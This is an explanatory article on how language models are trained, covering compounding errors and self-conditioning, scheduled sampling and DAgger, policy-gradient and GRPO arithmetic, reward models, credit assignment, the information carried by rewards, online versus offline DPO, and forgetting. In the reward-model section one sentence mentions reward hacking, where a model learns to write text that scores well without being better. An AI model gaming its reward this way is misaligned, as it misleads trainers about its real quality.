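A different loss would not necessarily help. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective made up of separate losses for each token can produce a model whose error is larger than the best candidate's by a factor of order H. This result comes from an unusual worst case. Unlike a transformer, the candidates in the proof share no parameters between positions. The best of them is only 2^−H away from the data, so even H times that distance is negligible for a long text. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that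 the effect is large in a real language model. The factor for the ordinary log-likelihood loss is more worrying because it can also apply when the best candidate's error is large enough to notice.

An alternative called the ρ-estimator keeps C constant by comparing the probabilities that pairs of candidates assign to whole texts. It requires finding the strongest rival to each candidate, which is impractical for large networks. For a simplified class of language models, the paper also shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than a factor that grows with length.

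The two papers are consistent. If one of the candidates matches the source exactly, the smallest distance is zero, so the term multiplied by H disappears and leaves the bound of Foster and colleagues. A transformer is unlikely to reproduce the distribution of internet text exactly, so the assumption of Rohatgi and colleagues is more realistic. Only measurement can settle how much accuracy a real model loses as the text gets longer.

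### Early measurements

Tianxing He and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefixes should have led to much better text. The real prefixes improved the scores for the next 20 tokens by about 1% at most, and the gain did not increase as the prefixes grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters also saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text.

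When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real prefix, the model's next passage scored noticeably worse, but the drop in quality shrank as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops small errors from building up.

Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion three years later. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 50-token openings up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia to approximate the ideal writer. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length. When the model always chose the most likely token, the total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation, and the text tended to repeat the same sentence. Random sampling at temperature 1 reduced the excess to 39%.

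Their experiment also showed that perplexity, a standard measure equal to the exponential of the average loss per token, is a poor measure of this problem. Its correlation was 0.9997 with the error on true prefixes but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. Perplexity is computed only on true prefixes, so a model can score well on it and still write badly.

Differences in text length and decoding method probably explain part of the disagreement. He et al. looked at short passages of randomly sampled text, where loops have little time to develop. The later study's standard of comparison is also doubtful, because its "ideal" writer was another GPT-2 model that had not been trained to continue strange text either. *DistillLens* (2026) applies the same measure to small models that learn from a larger one, where the larger model is the actual target. The 2019 and 2022 findings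 are now mostly of historical interest because they concern models far weaker than current ones.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested much stronger models on keeping a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to the sum. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning, and a program could check the answer at every turn.

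Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. By the p^t formula, its accuracy must have averaged at most 95.5% per turn.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same each time, so any difference had to come from the errors. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, so one wrong total did not automatically make all the later turns wrong.

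When the history contained no errors, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell for all these models, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

They suggest that self-conditioning comes from next-token prediction itself. If a text contains many arithmetic mistakes, the most likely continuation contains more of them, and larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation. If that is right, self-conditioning differs from exposure bias in the original sense, because it doesn't require an unfamiliar prefix. A model that matched its training data perfectly could still add more mistakes to a calculation that already had some. The bound of Foster and colleagues would not prevent this,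 because it limits the model's distance from data that contain such errors.

Self-conditioning has no effect on the 50% horizon if a single mistake counts as failure, because the history contains no errors before the first mistake. It matters when a run can still succeed after a mistake, because it affects how many more follow.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to solve the task. The system also deleted earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped, but this works only if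 the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

Later work shows that reasoning only partly solves this problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before writing their own solution. On 13 competition mathematics problems from 2025, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, but that of GPT-5 only from 88% to 82%. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more than attempts made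 without it.

Reasoning protects better against a wrong total in the running-sum task than against a wrong solution to the same problem. This is probably because the model can ignore a wrong total if it works out the sum again, while a wrong solution gives it a whole line of argument to follow. The drafts came from a set of strong open models, so most of the models tested were not working from their own text.

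*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found self-conditioning within single long answers. Changing how much of a model's earlier text was correct changed the accuracy of what followed, and errors across the whole answer affected it about twice as much as errors in the last ten claims. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same.

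The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. An agent's mistakes may also have lasting effects outside the text. If it saves a wrong figure to a file, deleting the mistake from the conversation leaves the figure in the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments had no environment outside the text where an error could persist, so they could not separate the effect of the error's record in the conversation from the effect of the error itself.

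### Which part of the task fails

Keeping a running sum requires finding each number, adding it and keeping track of the total. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a similar task separately. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's own answers stayed in its history, and the correct response was known at every step.

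Over 20 runs, the counter made no errors in 8,000 steps, and errors in processing the current record stayed below 0.5% per step. But the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of the increase came from duplicates that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only occur late in a run. The model also began to report new codes as duplicates. At short distances, it missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on, so the decline was not uniform.

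The counter was reliable only while nothing disturbed it. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, but there was no detectable effect on the other processing. Serval also changed the counter in one of the model's earlier answers to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to the right value within two steps in all 20 runs.

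This failure differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly each time. The scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues would therefore have counted every step after the change as right. The error persisted because the model applied the correct procedure to a wrong starting value. A reliable record of the current value would help in such a case, but better arithmetic would not.

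Serval also tested whether any extra text would work as well as the reminder. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text present, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the true count before each message. A single reminder after the first error gave mixed results. The experiment used one small model family and a trivial counter, and the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count. A real system may not have such a program.

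### Two early remedies

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts training with prefixes made of true tokens, as in teacher forcing. As training goes on, it replaces more of them with tokens the model has generated. The method improved results on several tasks and formed part of the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

The target, however, is still the next token of the original reference. Suppose the reference is "60 plus 42 is 102" and the model replaces 42 with 32. Training then teaches the model to write 102 after "60 plus 32 is", which is wrong, because the reference provides the right continuation only for the original text. Generating the replacement tokens one after another also loses much of the speed of teacher forcing.

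In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts and an expert records what it would have done at every point the learner reached. The trainer adds these targets to the data and trains the learner again. If the learner has written "60 plus 32 is", the expert could supply 92, or go back and correct the 32. The method needs no reference text that matches the learner's output, but it needs an expert who can continue from anything the learner produces.

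In the older theory, DAgger was clearly better than plain imitation if the expert could recover easily from the learner's mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that this general advantage disappears when plain imitation uses the log-likelihood loss and the candidate models include the expert and share parameters across positions. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong move is easy to repair, so the learner does better by practising the repair. For language models, human experts would be far too slow to correct every token, so on-policy distillation uses a stronger model instead.

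## Learning from scores on the model's own answers

Trainers often have no expert or stronger model to correct every token, but they can still tell whether a finished answer is good. Reinforcement learning can be used in these cases because it needs only a judgment of the finished answer.

### One training step

Suppose the trainer knows that 17 × 6 is 102 but has no worked solution. In one step, the trainer:

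1. draws a group of samples from the current model, say eight;
2. gives each sample a reward of 1 if its final answer is 102 and 0 otherwise;
3. computes each sample's advantage, which compares its reward with the average for the group;
4. adjusts the parameters to make samples with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

With the probabilities in the earlier table, eight samples contain 102 twice, 112 four times and 92 twice on average. A common formula for the advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek:

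A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight samples are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct sample has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. If it divides the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight, the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54.

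The last step needs a gradient. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) × r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. A verifier is an ordinary program and has no gradient, but that doesn't matter, because the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Only the probability π does. The gradient of J is therefore the sum of r(y) × ∇π(y | x). Nobody can add this up over all possible texts, but the derivative of the logarithm gives ∇π = π × ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

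∇J = E[ r(y) × ∇log π(y | x) ]

This formula is the policy gradient. The log-probability of a sample is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The trainer therefore computes the same gradient as in supervised fine-tuning, with the sample in place of the reference text, and multiplies it by the reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe most reinforcement learning for language models this way, as supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

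The simplest version of the method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the group mean in GRPO. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sample leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from every reward cancel out on average. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It also lets wrong samples contribute, since a sample with a reward of zero produces no gradient without a baseline.

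Writing samples is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same group. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current model. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, the trainer maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the correct samples stop pushing once the probability of 102 has risen from 0.25 to more than 0.30. If it has fallen instead, the push continues. Clipping is hard on rare tokens, since one that starts at 0.001 loses its push above 0.0012, even if it begins the crucial step of a solution. Lambert describes a variant, GSPO, that avoids this by using a single ratio for the whole sample.

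The standard implementation also divides each sample's total loss by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which can favour long wrong answers. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects this bias.

### When all the samples score alike

If all eight samples are wrong, or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then contribute nothing to the gradient. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.

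| Correct samples out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*RePO* (2025) points out that this is a particular problem when tasks are much too easy or much too hard. At a success rate of 25%, about 10 in 100 groups of eight samples give no signal, though the model still has to write all the samples in them. This rises to 99 in 100 groups at a success rate of 0.1%, and 92 in 100 at 99%.

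The table also shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success among eight samples a much larger advantage than one of four successes, and a lone failure a much larger negative advantage than one of four failures. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division too, which removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, because a prompt the model has only just managed to solve once may be the most useful one in the batch.

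### The link to imitation

In the running example, only one string counts as correct. The expected reward is then simply the probability of that string, J = π(y*), and the derivative of the logarithm gives

∇log π(y*) = ∇π(y*) / π(y*) = ∇J / π(y*)

The left-hand side is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning follows when it raises the log-likelihood of the reference answer. It points in the same direction as the gradient from rewarding the model for producing that answer, but is larger by a factor of one over the answer's probability.

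For the logit of 102, the gradient of the expected reward is p × (1 − p) = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Dividing this by p gives 0.75, which is the push shown for supervised fine-tuning in the earlier table. The GRPO column below uses the typical group of two, four and two samples.

| Answer | Expected reward | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | +0.1875 | +0.433 | +0.75 |
| 112 | −0.125 | −0.289 | −0.50 |
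| 92 | −0.0625 | −0.144 | −0.25 |
| Probability of 102 after adding the pushes to the logits | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

A trainer could use any of these if the model gave 102 a probability of 25%. If the probability were one in a million, the push from the expected reward would be 0.000001, while the push from the likelihood would be 0.999999. Sampling makes this worse, because a trainer drawing eight samples at a time would need about 125,000 groups on average to see one correct answer.

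Davis and Recht use the identity to construct a deliberately impractical method for supervised learning. The trainer samples from the model until it produces the reference, then makes an ordinary fine-tuning update on it. This takes four tries on average when the reference is 102. It would take more than 10⁴⁵ tries for a 1,000-token reference in which the model gives every token a probability of 0.9.

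The same identity holds for each token of a reference text, and it is the source of the 1/p reward described earlier. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that the prefix before each token still comes from the reference, so writing the loss as a policy gradient doesn't give the model any practice in continuing its own text.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, regard the 1/p factor as a flaw because it becomes very large when the reference is unlikely. They cancel it with the weighting discussed earlier, which multiplies the loss at each token by the token's probability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 100,000 examples with worked solutions. The weighting raised its average score on five tests from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0%.

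The result probably arose because the model already had much of the skill and the weighting stopped unfamiliar phrasing in the references from overwriting it. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that started at 1.2% gained far less, reaching 4.7% with the weighting and 3.2% without it. Exploding gradients are an unlikely explanation, because the factor 1/p multiplies a gradient that shrinks along with p, so the resulting push on a logit never exceeds 1.

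### Many correct samples

When the trainer knows only the final answer, many different samples can be correct. Let p be their total probability. The common methods all raise p, but they give different weights to prompts of different difficulty:

| Method | Quantity it raises | Weight on ∇p | At p = 0.001 | At p = 0.25 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
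| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 31.6 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Log-likelihood of success | log p | 1/p | 1,000 | 4 | 1.01 |

The GRPO row assumes a very large group. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue for the last row and propose MaxRL. The gradient of log p equals the average of ∇log π over the correct samples, so following it amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers. In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

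However, reweighting can't help if none of the samples in the group is correct. With N samples per prompt, the average weight in MaxRL is at most N, so eight samples give a weight of at most 8, even when the full likelihood would give 1,000.

Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods by training image classifiers on ImageNet, where a full reference exists. One version used the log-likelihood loss on the correct label. Two others, REINFORCE and MaxRL, sampled labels and received a reward of 1 for each correct one. The likelihood version improved steadily, while REINFORCE made hardly any progress from its low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched the likelihood version using the same rewards as REINFORCE, which suggests that REINFORCE failed largely because of its weighting.

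For language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on mathematics, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four tests. It was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO when the system could draw many samples and a perfect verifier picked out the correct ones.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of these objectives to another, because a flexible enough model maximises all of them by putting all its probability on correct answers. Training runs stop long before that optimum, however, and the ImageNet experiment suggests that the choice of objective matters a good deal when most prompts are still hard.

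### Where the rewards come from

Verifiers supply the rewards for arithmetic and code, but they can't measure how clear an explanation is or how tactful a letter is. For such qualities, developers train a reward model on the choices that people or other models make between two answers to the same prompt.

The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every item has a hidden strength and wins a comparison in proportion to it. If the strengths are e^r(a) and e^r(b), the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

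P(a > b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that reads its internal state at the end of the answer and outputs a single number, r. Its loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

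This is the log-likelihood loss again, with the judge's choice as the known target. The reward model therefore learns by imitation, even though it then scores answers that have no reference answer.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2*. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choice as scores of 2 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. But it also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. If a reward model scores eight equally good answers between 1.00 and 1.02, the differences may be pure noise, but GRPO still stretches them into advantages of around plus or minus 1. A verifier would give all eight the same reward, which would produce no update.

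The basic loss also doesn't account for how strongly the judge preferred an answer. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap between the scores. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale. A more serious problem is reward hacking, in which the model learns to write text that scores well without being better.

### Which tokens deserve the credit

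A reward for a whole sample doesn't show which part made it succeed or fail. Suppose all eight samples begin "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is". Two continue with 42 and reach the correct answer, 102, while the other six continue with 48 and reach 108. GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so in the six wrong samples it pushes down the probability of the correct "60" as well as the incorrect "48".

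Averaging over the group fixes this. The token "60" occurs in all eight samples, so its advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0. The advantages for "42" add up to +3.46 and those for "48" to −3.46. Training therefore favors "42" over "48", the tokens that distinguish the good samples from the bad ones, even though the scores don't show where the mistake was.

The averaging works less well with long samples. Among tens of thousands of tokens, many phrases will by chance occur only in the correct samples, and the trainer raises their probability too. Averaging out these accidents takes more samples. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the player learns whether they won each game but not which moves decided it.

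*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that tokens also differ in how much credit they can carry. A token that the model was almost certain to write can explain little about why one sample succeeded and another failed. The paper predicts that training only on such tokens brings modest or short-lived gains, while training on positions where several tokens were likely can bring lasting ones. The logit gradient already favors those positions to some extent, because it is small for any token the model was almost certain to write.

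PPO, the older method from which GRPO took its clipping, addresses this problem with a second network that estimates, at every token, the reward the sample will eventually get. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the change in this estimate when the token is added. After "7 × 6 is", a perfect estimate would be 0.25. It would rise to 1 after "42", an advantage of +0.75, and fall to 0 after "48", an advantage of −0.25. All other tokens would get an advantage of zero. In practice the estimates are far from perfect. The second network is usually as large as the model itself, and Lambert notes that researchers have no established recipe for training it, which helps explain the appeal of GRPO.

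Process rewards score the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. In the version of GRPO that uses them, the trainer standardises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. If the three steps of a solution have standardised scores of +0.5, −1 and −1, their tokens get advantages of −1.5, −2 and −1. The faulty second step gets the largest penalty, but the correct first step also becomes less likely because the later steps scored poorly.

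A process reward requires more knowledge than a final answer provides, because a judge has to decide whether an unfinished argument is on the right track. That judge is usually a model, which can be wrong. The resulting signal is more detailed than a reward based on the final answer, but less reliable.

In distillation from a stronger model, the stronger model, or teacher, scores each token of the smaller model's answer. In one example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed naturally from the text before it.

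### How much a single reward can teach

If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average at most

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A reference answer to which the model gave a probability of p carries −log₂ p bits.

| Success rate | Bits from a reward | Bits from the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
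| 25% | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

Rewards compare well with known text as a training signal only when the model is already fairly good. At low success rates, nearly every sample fails, and the model learns almost nothing from these failures because they were expected. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model that starts with a success rate near zero spends most of its training in the range where rewards provide the least information.

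The disadvantage grows with the length of the sample. John Schulman and colleagues argue in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per sample. In their proof, the update is the gradient of the sample's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The trainer could compute the first factor without knowing anything about the reward, so all the information the update contains about the task must come through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage is rounded to one of B possible values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however long the sample or large the model.

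Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of this argument with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on instead. One of their runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which at one bit per sample provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard add-on for their 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. Training this add-on worked as well as training the whole model, but small add-ons did worse in supervised learning on large datasets. The researchers limit the claim to policy gradients, since a method that also learned to predict its environment could get much more information from each sample.

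The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training run. A reasoning sample of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit, and an agent's attempt at a long task may need a million tokens to provide as much. By this estimate, the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

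These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledges, and a model may learn less than they allow. Scoring partial success could also provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since success at a task is always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment matters very little.

The last point largely explains why reinforcement learning works so well even though a reward carries little information. Pre-training provides far more information about which token comes next, but most of it has little to do with whether an answer is right, whereas everything in a reward concerns the result the trainer wants. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about fine-tuning. A worked solution contains both the reasoning that matters and incidental choices of phrasing, and the loss doesn't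 separate them. With rewards and repeated sampling, features that affect success add up over many samples, and the rest cancel out, as "60" did above.

They tested this by training very few parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems, starting from 76% accuracy:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
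| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold much new mathematics, so the update must mostly improve how the model uses what it already knew. The size of the gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues also report a different set-up, in which training 13 parameters raised the same model's score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. Across six tests, most of them harder, the average score still rose by about ten points, from 40.3% to 50.1%. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't fully controlled, because the fine-tuning used solutions from another source, while reinforcement learning used the model's own text.

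When a model is fine-tuned on its own correct samples, the loss covers every token, as in pre-training. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information from outside is which samples passed, just as in reinforcement learning. Counting tokens can therefore mislead, because a loss on every token provides more information only if the text came from outside the model.

The optimistic and pessimistic accounts agree that the number of bits a task requires depends on what the model can already do. Picking out an answer that the model already writes a quarter of the time takes 2 bits. Learning a language from scratch takes far more bits than any practical number of pass-or-fail rewards could supply. Developers therefore often train the model on text that resembles the target task before reinforcement learning.

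They also largely agree that pre-training on the whole internet improves a model at thousands of things nobody had in mind, while training on rewards improves it mainly at the rewarded tasks. Because rewards carry little information, Ord expects models to become excellent at the skills developers choose to train but gain fewer unplanned abilities. The bit count alone can't establish this hypothesis, because a few bits may strengthen a habit that helps with many tasks, such as checking one's work.

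## What changes when the training samples are the model's own

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually differ both in whose text the model learns from and in how the trainer scores it. Comparing them can't show which difference matters, but two other methods cover the remaining combinations of text source and scoring method.

| | A signal for every token | One judgment on the whole answer |
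|---|---|---|
| Text from another source | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline preference training |
| The model's own text | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning, online preference training |

### The same judgments, offline and online

In preference training, the trainer knows which of two answers a judge preferred but has no correct answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without a separate reward model, by putting the model's own log-probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the rewards. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one, the loss is

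L = −log σ( log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.22.

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared this offline version with an online one that had the same loss, the same starting model and the same human judgments. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the human comparisons and had the starting model write 25 summaries for each prompt. The summaries with the highest and lowest scores became the new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones and counted how often the model won:

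| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline and online DPO took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. The result is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same human preference comparisons, and generating more summaries adds no human judgments.

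The paper proves that under ideal conditions the two versions should produce the same model. Suppose a reward model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b). Its prediction of the judge's choice depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers produces a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. The logarithms of the probabilities of a and b differ by r(a) − r(b), because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels. With scores of 2 and 1, answer a is e times as likely as b, and both the reward model and the policy predict that the judge picks a 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore turns the reward function that best fits the comparisons into the policy that best fits them, so training a separate reward model first has no advantage under these conditions.

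The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same preferences as the policy. A second theorem covers the version with a reference model and also assumes the network can represent the best possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap and found none of them sufficient:

- The new samples might contain extra information. But their labels come from the reward model, which has nothing new to add.
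- Offline training might fail to keep the model close to the reference model. Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
- More samples might make the optimisation easier, as extra numbers make a sudoku easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. An online round still helped when all the data came from one model.
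- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own.

In the single-source data, the starting model had written all the pairs, and GPT-4o replaced the human judges. Offline DPO reached 56.8% and online DPO from the same starting point reached 58.8%, so the gap was much smaller once the offline pairs were also the model's own text. Adding an online round after the offline one, with samples from the improved model, raised the result to 65.2%. Samples from the current model may help in practice even when they contain no new information about preferences, although the model that reached 65.2% also had more training.

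Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler to learn than writing one, so learning a good reward model should take fewer comparisons than learning a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while offline training searches among all policies. In support, they found that a small reward model chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the model that wrote them, and that an even larger reward model did no better.

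If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. In the second, summaries were scored by their overlap with a hidden human summary. A judge can't compute this score without knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Offline training scored 0.354 and the online round 0.352.

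Two-word summaries are also too short for much exposure bias, so the first test alone is inconclusive, but the second used summaries of normal length. The evidence still comes from small models and one kind of task. The theorem is also less relevant to a verifier that tests every new sample, because each test result is new information.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. Fine-tuning used a complete answer for each prompt, while reinforcement learning used only a reward for success,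 with no KL penalty.

Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the comparison between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning used dozens of trained models to find the best trade-offs each method could reach. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, and the loss was steepest in mathematics.

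The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the divergence from the original model π₀ to the trained model π on prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The fit was closer, at 96%, in a toy experiment where training could run to completion. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many different ways. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's original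 output caused less forgetting than either. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on which correct answers the model learns, and other methods can also find answers that cause little forgetting.

Suppose the original network sees an even digit and gives 4 a probability of 0.4, 8 a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.5. If only its correct samples, the even answers, are kept, 80% of them are 4 and 20% are 8. A network that matches this distribution has a divergence KL(π‖π₀) of ln 2, about 0.69, the lowest possible for a network that is always correct. Always answering 4 would give 0.92, and learning from labels that are always 8 would give 2.30.

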